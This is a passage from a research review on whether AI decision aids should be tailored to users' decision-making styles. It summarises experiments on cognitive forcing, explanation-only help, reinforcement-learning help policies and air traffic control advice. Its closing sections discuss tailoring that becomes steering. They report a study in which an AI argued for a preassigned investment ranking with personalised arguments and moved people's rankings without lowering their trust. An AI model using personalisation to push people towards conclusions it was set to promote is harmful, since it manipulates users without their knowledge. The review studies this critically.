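Another null result comes from comparing maximizers, who look for the best option, with satisficers, who settle for a good one. In *Investigating the Decision-Making Behavior of Maximizers and Satisficers*, Jugovac, Nunes and Jannach (2018) studied how the two groups choose when a system recommends options. According to Mei and colleagues, they found no difference in how the groups interacted with the recommendations. Coba also describes the result as null, but cites an earlier experiment in which maximizers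 were more satisfied with their choices than satisficers, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

### Why the findings conflict

Small samples explain part of the disagreement. If the true correlation between a trait and a behaviour is 0.10, a study with 149 people has about a 23% chance of detecting it, one with 288 people about 39%, and one with 810 people about 81%. The smaller studies would therefore probably miss a small effect of style. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find, because only a large correlation can reach significance. With 36 people, a correlation must be at least 0.33 to be significant, so the correlation of 0.36 for rational users of SERA is probably too high.

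Short questionnaires are a weaker explanation. Random error in a score lowers its correlation with everything else, but the correction is modest. Mei and colleagues' buckpassing scale had a reliability of 0.81. The share of verdicts a person opened is also an imperfect measure, with a reliability of about 0.69 if the spread due to luck is as estimated above. An observed correlation of 0.10 would then correspond to a true one of:

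0.10 ÷ √(0.81 × 0.69) ≈ 0.13

Perfect measurement would therefore leave style a weak predictor. Khadar and colleagues' longer questionnaire didn't rescue the linear results for personality either.

The studies also measured different outcomes, such as whether people asked for advice, read the reasons, followed the advice or reached the right answer. Style should most directly influence whether people ask, because the questionnaires cover similar habits. Accuracy also depends on what the person knows, how hard the case is and whether the AI is correct. Mei and colleagues linked style to asking for advice and reading the reasons but not to accuracy, which is compatible with Cau and Spano finding no link between NFC and accuracy.

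It also matters whether people can choose to see the advice. If the recommendation is already on the screen, buckpassers can't ask for it more often than anyone else. Mei and colleagues suggest that their experiment differed in this way from Jugovac and colleagues' study, which had a null result. The evidence on NFC partly agrees. In Buçinca and colleagues' work, people high in NFC clicked for optional help more often than people low in it (52% against 21%). Cau and Spano also describe two experiments on music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues. NFC affected how explanations changed people's confidence when they had to open the explanations themselves, but it had no effect on how people perceived explanations that were always visible.

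Decision-making style has more opportunity to show when advice is optional, but making advice optional doesn't guarantee an effect, and style can matter even when everyone gets the same help. An earlier experiment by Cau and Spano offered explanations on request and found no difference between people high and low in NFC. Gajos and Mamykina showed everyone an explanation without a recommendation, and people high in NFC learned more from it.

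Attitudes to AI may predict its use better than general decision-making habits do. In the food-myth experiment, people who thought chatbots were usually or always correct had 29% higher odds of opening a verdict than people who didn't, about the same effect as a buckpassing score five points higher. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes Wharton School research in which people tended to adopt an AI's answers without critical thought, and high trust in AI was the risk factor.

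### How large the effect could be

The results are easier to compare as correlations. For reading time, the correlation is the coefficient times the standard deviation of the style score, divided by the standard deviation of reading time. For buckpassing, this is −0.40 × 3.03 ÷ 10.7, or about −0.11. Yes-or-no outcomes can be converted in a similar way. All the figures are approximate, and Li and colleagues' results can't be converted.

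| Study | Trait and outcome | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Buckpassing and opening the verdict | 0.08 |
| | Buckpassing and time on explanations | −0.11 |
| | Vigilance and time on explanations | 0.11 |
| | Buckpassing and self-reported reliance | 0.14 |
| | Buckpassing and accuracy | 0.00 |
| *Conversational Decision Support*, first experiment | Rational style and use | 0.20 |
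| | Avoidant style and use | 0.21 |
| *Conversational Decision Support*, second experiment | Rational style and requests for summaries | 0.36 |
| Nimmo and colleagues | Openness and understanding of the system | −0.19 |
| Cau and Spano | NFC and accuracy | 0.01 |

The largest study deserves the most weight, and its correlations between style and behaviour are all close to 0.1. A reasonable estimate is that style has a correlation of about 0.1 with how often people seek advice and how long they read it, and perhaps 0.2 for some kinds of help, which is between 1% and 4% of the variation. The best estimate of its correlation with accuracy is close to zero. No study in the table measured whether overreliance differs by decision-making style under the strict definition, which requires people to give an answer before they see the advice, so the effect on safety is mostly unknown.

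A correlation of 0.1 is of little use for sorting individuals. Suppose a designer wants to identify the half of users who will open the most verdicts and picks the half with the highest buck-passing scores. By the median-split formula used earlier for measurement error, the designer would be right about 53% of users, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.2 would raise this to 56%. A designer who used style to predict how people will treat advice would therefore misclassify nearly half of them, and in the invented example of the detailed and brief screens, tailoring stopped being worthwhile once the system misclassified one user in three.

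Style could still matter in a way these correlations would not show. Buckpassers and vigilant people might behave alike with one interface but do best with different ones. Mei and colleagues used a single interface, so their experiment could not have shown this.

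## Does tailored support lead to better decisions?

To find out whether different groups of users need different interfaces, researchers have to test at least two kinds of support on each group and compare the results. One line of such experiments sorts people by Need for Cognition (NFC) and began with *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a study of cognitive forcing.

### Cognitive forcing for people high and low in NFC

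The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten options. A simulated AI recommended an ingredient to remove and a replacement. On a quarter of the meals, it recommended replacing something other than the main source of carbohydrates.

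Two designs showed the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three other designs used cognitive forcing by making participants click to see the advice, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. In the final condition, participants worked without AI.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, people followed the advice 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by bad advice.

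Across all the meals, though, cognitive forcing made no significant difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% of the time when they saw the advice at once. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, dropping from about 72% to 67% judging by the averages, probably because they rejected more good advice. They also tended to catch the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

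Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants into two groups at the median NFC score.

| | High NFC, advice at once | High NFC, cognitive forcing | Low NFC, advice at once | Low NFC, cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
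| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |

Overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell by a significant 20 percentage points in the high-NFC group and a non-significant 13 points in the low-NFC group. The researchers concluded that cognitive forcing mainly benefits people high in NFC. However, they tested each group separately, which doesn't establish that the two reductions differ. Judging by the published standard errors, the 7-point difference between them has a margin of error of more than 20 points.

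The high-NFC group also overrelied more to begin with. People low in NFC more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI had not recommended (38% of the time, compared with 16% for people high in NFC). A low rate of overreliance can therefore reflect confusion as well as independent judgment.

These results give no reason to design differently for the two groups. Cognitive forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, and it didn't significantly change either group's performance across all the meals. The researchers still suggested adapting support by using cognitive forcing only for the decisions where it was likely to help most, and predicting these from the AI's uncertainty and the user's NFC.

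### Explanations without recommendations

Another way to make people think is to leave out the recommendation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. They asked three questions on each of eight nutrition facts. The first tested what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

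The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised change = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% would therefore score 0.5. If a person's score fell, the researchers divided the change by the first score instead.

They tested three forms of AI help in separate experiments with 251, 268 and 221 people. The figures in brackets are for questions the same people answered without AI, learning only whether they were right.

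| AI help | Improvement while the help was on screen | Learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Explanation only | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three forms improved people's immediate answers, but people learned measurably only when given an explanation without a recommendation. A replication of that experiment gave the same result. To use a remark such as "avocados are a significant source of fat", people had to work out which meal it favoured, and Gajos and Mamykina think this effort made them learn.

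People high in need for cognition (NFC) learned more from the explanations (0.39) than people low in NFC (0.26). Without AI, the two groups didn't differ significantly. The low-NFC group still learned much more from the explanations than people did on average without AI (0.14).

These experiments show that people can learn from explanations alone. The AI was always right, so the experiments didn't test whether people can use explanations to notice bad advice.

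### A system that learns which help to give

Buçinca and colleagues built on both studies in their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system uses rewards to learn which actions to take. The study has appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, according to AlphaGalileo's 2026 press release *AI Recommendations*.

Participants chose between two sets of exercises for a fictitious person. One such person, Daniel, is a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. Daniel's first set contains pilates, tai chi and yoga, and his second contains running, dancing and rope skipping. An expert in human movement had decided which set was better. The first was better for Daniel because the second does little for flexibility.

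For each question, the system could give no help, only an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. A correct recommendation for Daniel came with the explanation that pilates supports flexibility, while an incorrect one came with a true but irrelevant remark, such as that running would push him to the highest intensity he could manage.

The system chose the form of help according to five facts about the situation, which together make up the state.

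| Part of the state | Possible values |
|---|---|
| The user's NFC | Low or high |
| The consideration that decides the case | Intensity, goal, medical condition or safety |
| The AI's recommendation | Right or wrong |
| The user's record so far on cases with the same consideration | Below or above 60% correct |
| The user's score on three opening questions | Below or above 50% correct |

These values combine into 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. With four forms of help for each state, the system had to estimate 256 values.

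To collect data, the researchers had 142 people answer 33 questions each. Nine were tests without help. For the other 24, the system varied the form of help at random, so that the researchers could see what followed from each. They scored every answer with this reward:

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

Here *p* is 1 if the user's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value *d* scores, in the same way, a later test question on the same consideration, which the user answers without help. λ (lambda) sets how much learning counts relative to accuracy. Suppose a user follows a correct recommendation but later fails the test question. The reward is 1 if λ is 0 (only accuracy counts), 0 if λ is 1 (only learning counts), and 0.5 if λ is 0.5.

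The system then estimated the value of each form of help with a method called Q-learning. After each answer, it updated its estimate *Q* for the help *a* that it had given in state *s*:

new *Q(s, a)* = *Q(s, a)* + α × [*r* + γ × (highest *Q* in the next state) − *Q(s, a)*]

The number α (alpha) is the step size, and γ (gamma) is the weight on later rewards. To optimise accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0, so each estimate moved towards the latest result. If the estimate was 0.60 and α was 0.1, a right answer raised it to 0.64 and a wrong one lowered it to 0.54. To optimise learning, they set γ to 0.99, which gave later questions almost full weight. They ran the whole data set through this formula 200 times, with smaller steps each time, and chose the help with the highest estimate in each state.

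Each estimate rested on little data. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions outside the tests, or about 13 for each combination of state and help. The AI was wrong on a quarter of these questions, so combinations with a wrong recommendation had only about seven decisions each. Even with 13 decisions, an accuracy estimate of 65% has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Many of the policy's individual choices must therefore be partly luck, although a pattern that recurs across many states can still be real.

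### Results for each NFC group

The researchers tested the policies on new people, 316 in the first experiment and 964 in the second. Each participant who received an optimised policy got the version for their own NFC group. The researchers mainly compared these policies with fixed support, which showed a recommendation and explanation for every question. The table gives the share of questions people answered correctly while they had help.

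| | Policy optimised for accuracy | Fixed support | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, high NFC | 75% | 67% | 71% |
| First experiment, low NFC | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Second experiment, high NFC | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Second experiment, low NFC | 77% | 67% | 73% |

The accuracy policy was significantly better than fixed support for both groups in both experiments. In the second experiment, people with the accuracy policy also did better than people with a policy that always showed only the explanation and people with one that chose the help at random.

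Some participants also achieved human-AI complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together decided more accurately than either did alone. In the first experiment, these were the people high in NFC, who scored 59% on their own. In the second, they were the people low in NFC. AlphaGalileo says complementarity occurred "in many cases", but the researchers report it for only one group in each experiment.

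Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in NFC scored 66% on the final test after using the policy optimised for learning, compared with 56% after using the accuracy policy. That difference was significant, but people given the standard fixed support scored 64%, so the learning policy had no clear advantage over it. People high in NFC learned about the same amount with every policy. In the second experiment, the learning and accuracy policies didn't differ significantly for either group.

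In the second experiment, people low in NFC learned the most with an untailored design that always showed only the explanation. They scored 66% on the final test, compared with 58% when they had also seen the recommendation. People high in NFC scored 62% with the explanation alone and 63% with both. If learning were the only aim, a designer could give everyone explanations alone and lose almost nothing.

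However, accuracy is also an aim, and people low in NFC did worse with only an explanation when the AI was wrong. They answered incorrectly 76% of the time, compared with 59% when they also saw the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina's study could not have detected this because its AI was always correct. Users may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. They may also have taken it as a recommendation, since a remark in favour of running points fairly clearly to the set that contains running.

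### Where the accuracy gain came from

One of the five facts in the state was whether the AI's recommendation was right. The researchers took this from the answer key, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The accuracy policies relied heavily on this fact, mostly showing the recommendation when it was right and often giving no help when it was wrong.

By a rough calculation, withholding the AI's advice whenever it was wrong would raise accuracy by about 6 points among people high in need for cognition (NFC), without any tailoring to the person. In the first experiment, people who saw a wrong recommendation with its explanation followed it 63% of the time, so they were right 37% of the time. People high in NFC were right 59% of the time on their own. The AI was wrong on 29% of the questions, so the estimated gain is 0.29 × (59 − 37) ≈ 6.4 points. The accuracy policy actually beat fixed support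 by 8 points in this group.

A real system can only estimate its own certainty. Suppose a system used this estimate to withhold 60% of its wrong recommendations, but also withheld 15% of its correct ones. Withholding the wrong recommendations would raise the accuracy of people high in NFC by about 3.8 percentage points. Withholding the correct ones would lower it by about 2.1 points, because these people were right about 79% of the time with a correct recommendation and 59% without one. The net gain would be less than 2 points.

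The researchers also checked whether NFC had shaped the policies. They randomly shuffled the NFC labels among the 142 people 1,000 times, each time learning new policies from the shuffled data and measuring how much the two groups' policies differed. For the accuracy policies, 10% of the shuffles produced a larger difference than the real labels did (p = 0.10), so the apparent effect of NFC could easily be due to chance. For the learning policies, only 0.2% did (p = 0.002).

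The learning policies gave people low in NFC more explanations without recommendations and more help on request. They more often gave people high in NFC a recommendation with an explanation, perhaps because those people would think about the explanation anyway. This is good evidence that the best way to teach people depends on their NFC, at least in the data from those 142 people. But the learning policies had only a small and inconsistent benefit when tested on new people.

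The accuracy policies did differ in one suggestive way. When the AI was wrong, the policy for people high in NFC tended to give no help, while the policy for people low in NFC also used help on request. This is probably because people low in NFC clicked to see optional advice so rarely that offering it was nearly the same as giving no help, whereas people high in NFC would have seen many of the wrong recommendations.

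The study lacks two comparisons. It did not test either group with the other group's policy, so people high in NFC might have done just as well with the policy for people low in NFC. It also did not test a policy that accounted for the AI's errors and the user's knowledge but ignored NFC, so the results do not show how much accuracy the system would lose without the NFC questionnaire.

### Students who ignored explanations

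In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) built support for one type of person and tested it on people of that type. Their tutoring program teaches university students an algorithm for finding solutions that satisfy several constraints at once. The program gives hints when a student seems to be using it ineffectively, and the student can click a button to read up to six pages on why and how the AI chose the hint.

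The redesign drew on *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), an earlier study of the same program by Conati and colleagues. They found that students low in NFC paid less attention to the explanations. They also found that students low in conscientiousness, the personality trait of being dedicated and well organised, learned more when the program offered explanations, while highly conscientious students learned more without them. This comparison involved only 30 students with explanations and 17 without, so each half of the smaller group had eight or nine people.

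Bahel and colleagues designed a new version for students low in both traits, who might benefit from explanations but were unlikely to open them. It showed the first page of the explanation beside each hint. If students tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, they saw a message encouraging them to keep reading. The researchers chose 27 seconds because it was the median time that students high in NFC had spent on the explanations in the earlier study.

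Twenty students with the new version and 16 with the original entered the analysis. All scored below the earlier study's medians on both traits.

| | New version | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the first page of the explanation | 14 of 20 | 3 of 16 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Average learning gain, as a share of the possible gain | 0.7 | 0.2 |

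The automatic first page seems to have accounted for most of the effect, since seven of the ten students who saw the box dismissed it. Students with the new version also said they understood the hints better. They tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing, but the difference was not significant.

The difference in learning was 2.88 standard deviations, nearly ten times the average benefit of about 0.3 in the more favourable pooled research on matching lessons to learning styles. An effect that large from one extra window is hard to believe. Bahel and colleagues don't say whether they assigned students to the two versions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Across all students, those who looked at the explanations longer tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.5). But the two students with the original version who spent by far the longest on the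 later pages learned very little.

Even if the new version works, the study can't show that it suits one type of student better than another, because no students high in NFC or conscientiousness used it. Of the nine students who never opened the original explanations, three said they hadn't noticed the button and four said they saw no need for an explanation. A simpler remedy might be to make the button more visible, which would help anyone who had missed it, whatever their NFC.

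The earlier crossover is the best reason to think the new version could be worse for some students. If conscientious students really learn less when explanations are available, putting an explanation beside every hint might harm their learning. A trial of both versions with both types of student would show whether it does.

### Interfaces for rational decision-makers

*Conversational versus graphical user interfaces* (Liu, Rietz and Maedche, 2025) studied rational decision style instead of NFC. In a laboratory experiment, people made repeated decisions using a conversational interface, in which users type or speak as they would to a person, or a graphical one, with elements such as menus and buttons. Conversational interfaces take less effort to learn, but graphical ones had advantages once people used them repeatedly. These advantages were greatest for people with high rationality scores.

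Liu and colleagues conclude that designers should consider both how often people will use a decision aid and how rational their decision style is. The evidence for considering frequency of use is stronger, because a single interface may suit everyone in repeated use, even if rational people benefit from it most. The researchers measured how long people took and how they perceived the interfaces, but not whether they decided correctly. A user who finishes sooner may have compared the options efficiently or skipped some of them.

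Other experiments have linked users' traits to the explanations they prefer. Bahel and colleagues cite a study by Naveed and colleagues in which rational and intuitive shoppers preferred different explanations for recommended cameras. They also cite Millecamp and colleagues, who personalised explanations in a music recommender. Users with little musical experience preferred text-only explanations, while users low in openness preferred explanations with graphs. Such results can help a designer make a product more pleasant, but they don't show which explanations improve decisions.

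### Support that saves effort

Cognitive forcing makes people think harder, while a decision aid that organises information reduces the effort needed, and the two seem to help different people. In *Enhancing decision quality through computer-based decision aids*, Vogrincic-Haselbacher, Behlau and colleagues (2025) asked 206 people to choose a mobile phone contract for someone with a given pattern of calls, texts and data use. Participants had up to 30 minutes to choose from 48 contracts from 11 providers. The contracts differed in monthly price, allowances and extra charges.

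The researchers tested the effects of offering a computer-based decision aid and of promoting it. The message stressed that the aid was useful, easy to use and recommended by a consumer protection authority. Promotion led more people to use the aid, and those who did made better choices. The benefit appeared mainly among people low in NFC.

The researchers had predicted this pattern. People who enjoy thinking will work through the small print anyway, so an aid that does the comparison for them adds little. It does more for people who dislike such work, by making up for some of the details they would otherwise miss. By the same reasoning, cognitive forcing and explanations without recommendations might favour people high in NFC, since both work only if the user is willing to put in the effort.

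NFC may therefore predict who will benefit from a given kind of support, but whether high- or low-NFC users benefit more depends on whether the support adds or removes effort. This can help designers choose a single design for all users. For example, a consumer website whose least motivated visitors make the worst choices could offer everyone a comparison tool.

### Giving each group the other's design

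Several of these experiments tested the same designs on people high and low in NFC, as Pashler and colleagues' standard of evidence requires. One group often gained more than the other, but no design reliably improved one group's decisions while making the other's worse. Researchers tested the designs they had made specifically for one group, the reinforcement-learning policies and the new tutoring explanations, only on that group. Swaroop and colleagues did swap policies between groups in their follow-up with the alien puzzles, but they grouped people by observed overreliance, not decision-making style.

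An experiment on decision-making style could use the same arrangement. Researchers would build one design for each of two groups, then randomly assign half of each group to the other group's design. In the earlier invented example, design A was 4 percentage points better for cautious users and design B was 6 points better for intuitive users. The experiment would have to confirm both differences, because if design A were not better for cautious users, design B could be best for everyone.

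A standard formula gives the number of people needed for each combination of group and design:

people per combination = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If each person makes 20 decisions, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, and real differences in skill might raise this to 12. Detecting a difference of 4 points would then take about 141 people per combination, or 564 in all. But errors in the questionnaire would shrink the measured difference to about 2.3 points, as in the earlier calculation, raising the total to about 1,700.

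This experiment is large but feasible, since the second test of the reinforcement-learning policies had 964 participants. By the same calculation, smaller studies can't rule out a modest crossover. The cognitive forcing experiment, for example, had 199 participants and six designs, and each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per design they used.

| Study | Trait | What the researchers varied or tailored | Comparison | Outcome |
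|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing | NFC | Extra steps before users could see or accept advice | Advice shown at once, for both groups | Less overreliance, with a larger drop for high NFC; no gain in overall accuracy |
| Gajos and Mamykina | NFC | Explanation without a recommendation | No AI help, for both groups | Better answers and more learning; high NFC learned more |
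| Buçinca and colleagues, reinforcement learning | NFC, along with the AI's correctness and the user's knowledge | Form of help for each question | Fixed support; no group got the other's policy | Higher accuracy for both groups in both experiments; no reliable gain in learning |
| *Toward Personalized XAI* | Conscientiousness | Whether students could open explanations | Hints without explanations, for both groups | Crossover in learning, in a small sample |
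| Bahel and colleagues | Low NFC and low conscientiousness | Explanations that opened automatically | Original explanations; no students high in the traits | Much more learning, in a small sample |
| Liu and colleagues | Rational decision style | Conversational or graphical interface | Each other | Graphical interface better in repeated use, especially for rational people; accuracy not an outcome |
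| Vogrincic-Haselbacher and colleagues | NFC | A decision aid and a message promoting it | A control condition | Better choices, mainly for low NFC |

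## Should support match a user's style or offset it, and when does tailoring become steering?

Fitting support to a user's style can mean matching that style or offsetting it, and a designer has to choose between the two before anyone can test the design. Suppose a borrower decides quickly and trusts first impressions. The designer could match that style by showing a short recommendation and an "accept" button, or offset it by making the borrower wait or by asking for a choice before showing the advice.

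The four loan screens described earlier mix matching and offsetting. The quick user's screen matches a taste for brevity by putting both total costs in one line, and offsets haste by delaying the "accept" button. The table separates the two aims for the same borrower with a leaking roof. Its entries are illustrations, not test results.

| Style | Matching | What could go wrong | Offsetting | What could go wrong |
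|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | A full comparison with sources | The borrower keeps comparing while the roof leaks | A short list and a deadline | The borrower misses a hidden fee |
| Intuitive and quick | A short answer | The borrower accepts a wrong answer | A pause, or a request to answer first | The borrower clicks through or stops using the adviser |
| Buckpassing | A single recommendation | The AI's mistake becomes the borrower's | A question to answer before the advice | The borrower feels stressed and asks someone else to decide |

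The argument for matching support to a user's style is that people are more likely to use an adviser that suits them, and they can't benefit from advice they don't use. Offsetting the style is meant to reduce the errors it produces. If quick users accept wrong advice because they don't examine it, a shorter answer would match their style but give them even less to examine.

Offsetting a user's style has two practical problems. First, people may dislike or evade it. Buçinca and colleagues found that the steps that caught the most errors were the least popular. Second, a designer has to know which errors a style produces. Buckpassers in the food-myth experiment were about as accurate as everyone else, so slowing them all down would burden many people who weren't making extra mistakes.

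### Controllers who received their own solutions

Researchers in air traffic control ran an unusually direct test of matching by giving controllers advice copied from their own past decisions. Several attempts to introduce software that suggests how to keep aircraft a safe distance apart have failed because controllers didn't accept it.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, attributes part of the problem to systems and users solving problems differently. Strategic conformance is the degree to which a system's apparent way of solving a problem matches the user's. For example, when two aircraft are on crossing paths, one controller may turn one behind the other and move on to other traffic, while another controller may turn both slightly so that they share the detour. Software designed to save fuel may suggest something else.

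For the main experiment, Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst recruited 16 controllers in Ireland. They first handled two-minute traffic simulations without advice. Each simulation contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, and the researchers repeated these conflicts, disguising them by rotating the map and renaming the waypoints. About two weeks later, the controllers handled the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. In fact, half the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers later said they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

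Participants accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also agreed more strongly with their own solutions and responded to them faster, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Both kinds of solution resolved the conflict, so the 18-point gap is good evidence that people more readily accept solutions that resemble theirs.

The controllers still rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a description of the follow-up project, suggests that controllers might be inconsistent or might resist advice from any source, human or automated.

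Westin found more support for inconsistency. Controllers facing the same conflict four times tended to keep the same broad strategy, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but varied the direction and size of the turn. When five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from a person or a machine, they slightly favoured the human adviser in questionnaires but not in the simulation. A third experiment, with nine trainees, found only a slight advantage for matched advice.

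### When controllers preferred the computer's solution

Westin, Borst and colleagues used real machine-learning models for some of the advice in a later experiment, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They analysed the responses of 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller received personal advice based on their own past solutions, group advice based on many controllers' solutions, and optimised advice that ignored controllers' preferences.

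The results varied between the two countries and between the two traffic scenarios in each. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal or group advice. In one Swedish scenario, controllers preferred both the personal and the group advice to the optimised advice.

The optimised advice differed between the countries. In Italy, it came early, recommended a small turn and left about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, it came later than most controllers would have acted and left more than 10 nautical miles. The Italian controllers may simply have liked efficient solutions, whether or not they were their own.

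The personal advice was also only an approximation of each controller's style. The researchers had six solutions from each controller for each scenario, too few to train a stable model, so they worked out each person's pattern from the recordings. In the Italian scenario where optimised advice did best, controllers rated it as closer to their own preference than the "personal" advice. Matching is therefore difficult in practice, because a system may need many observations to learn a habit, and the habit may be too inconsistent to learn.

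Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. Controllers tended to respond more favourably to the optimised advice if they usually left about as much space between aircraft as it did. This finding supports the conclusion more clearly than the comparison of models does. Matching a controller's preferred spacing might achieve much of the benefit without copying their whole style.

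### Why acceptance is a poor measure of safety

In the Irish experiment, the researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Because the advice always did solve it, the experiment couldn't show whether controllers would also accept wrong advice more often when it resembled their own solutions.

Acceptance can rise for a bad reason. In the same experiment, controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, a difference about as large as the effect of matching. Westin, Hilburn and Borst suggest that controllers under time pressure may not have fully evaluated the advice.

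Matching a user's answer also removes disagreement that could alert them to a mistake. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. An adviser that copies their answers can't flag any of the 10 mistakes. An adviser that also gets 90 right, but whose errors are independent of the person's, can flag some of them by disagreeing.

| | Copying adviser | Independent adviser |
|---|---|---|
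| Both right | 90 | 81 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 1 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 9 |
| Only the adviser right | 0 | 9 |

The copying adviser never gives the person a reason to reconsider, so they still get 90 right. The independent adviser disagrees with them 18 times. If they settle two-thirds of these disagreements correctly, both when they were right at first and when the adviser was, they get 81 + 12 = 93 right. The copying adviser is therefore less useful, even though the person accepts all of its answers and only 91 of the independent adviser's.

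Support that matches its answers to a user's style can copy the user's errors. Matching only the form, such as showing the same recommendation as a table or a paragraph, avoids this, although leaving out details can still hide the AI's errors. Matching the answer does less harm when several answers are equally good. For example, if turning either of two aircraft is safe and efficient, an air traffic controller who prefers to turn the left-hand one may as well get that advice.

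Westin recognises these limits and warns that a system's familiar behaviour could hide poor performance. Matching may matter mainly when a system is new, and it may hinder teams whose members need to understand one another's solutions. Westin suggests that a system could first win acceptance by matching a controller's style, then gradually move towards a better strategy. It could also explain why the controller's usual solution would not suit a particular case.

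That sequence combines matching with offsetting, and it could make a good training programme. But a salesperson could use the same sequence, agreeing with a customer until the customer trusts them and then recommending the expensive loan. Whether such a system teaches or manipulates depends on where it leads the user and whether the user knows.

### Messages matched to maximizers

Designers can also match the wording of a message to a person's decision-making style. Shin (2025), in *Personalizing Digital Self-Control Tools*, asked 64 people to work on three daily habits for five days with phone reminders. Some received reminders to do something, and others to avoid something. Shin used a questionnaire to classify half the participants as maximizers and half as satisficers.

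Maximizers reported more change with the reminders to avoid something (14.3 out of 21) than with the other kind (11.6). Satisficers scored about 12 with either. Shin recommends telling maximizers what they could lose and giving satisficers easy tasks.

The scores don't justify two sets of reminders, because giving everyone the "avoid" version would have produced the highest average. They are also weak evidence that the wording caused the difference. Each combination of style and reminder had only 16 people, who rated their own progress. One group also listed personal habits to start, while the other listed habits to fix.

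If the effect is real, wording that makes a maximizer more likely to drop a bad habit might also make her more likely to take Loan A, the more expensive one.

### An AI that argued from people's own lives

*Annie, Are You Okay?*, by Rahman, Cowan and Desai, tested how much two kinds of personalisation can influence a decision. The 240 participants, all Americans who had invested in the stock market, ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, a task with no objectively correct answer. The researchers used figures from real companies, removed the names, and gave arguments for and against investing in each.

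Participants then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. The researchers rotated through all six possible orders, regardless of the participant's own ranking. After at least five messages, participants ranked the companies again.

The researchers varied the AI's manner and its argument independently, which produced four groups of 60 people. For half the participants, the AI adjusted its manner, such as its tone, punctuation and length of reply, to their scores on a personality test, so a very extraverted person might get exclamation marks and emojis. Separately, for half the participants, the AI linked the case for its ranking to their values and to facts such as their job, age, income and household. The evidence, the order of the arguments and the AI's way of choosing a ranking stayed the same.

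To measure influence, the researchers added up how many places each company was from its position in the AI's ranking:

movement towards the AI = distance before the conversation − distance after it

If the AI ranked the companies A, B, C and a participant ranked them B, A, C, two companies were each one place off, so the distance was 2. A participant who then adopted the AI's ranking moved 2 points. The largest possible distance was 4.

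| | Manner not matched | Manner matched | Arguments not personalised | Arguments personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced, from 1 to 7 | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right, from 1 to 7 | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted the AI's performance, from 0 to 7 | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |

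Personalised arguments clearly changed people's rankings and moved them towards the AI's. Matching the AI's manner to the user's had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking when the manner matched, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, and on average people's rankings moved no closer to the AI's.

Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how people rated the AI's quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness, or whether they would use it again. Anyone looking only at these ratings would conclude that personalising the arguments made no difference.

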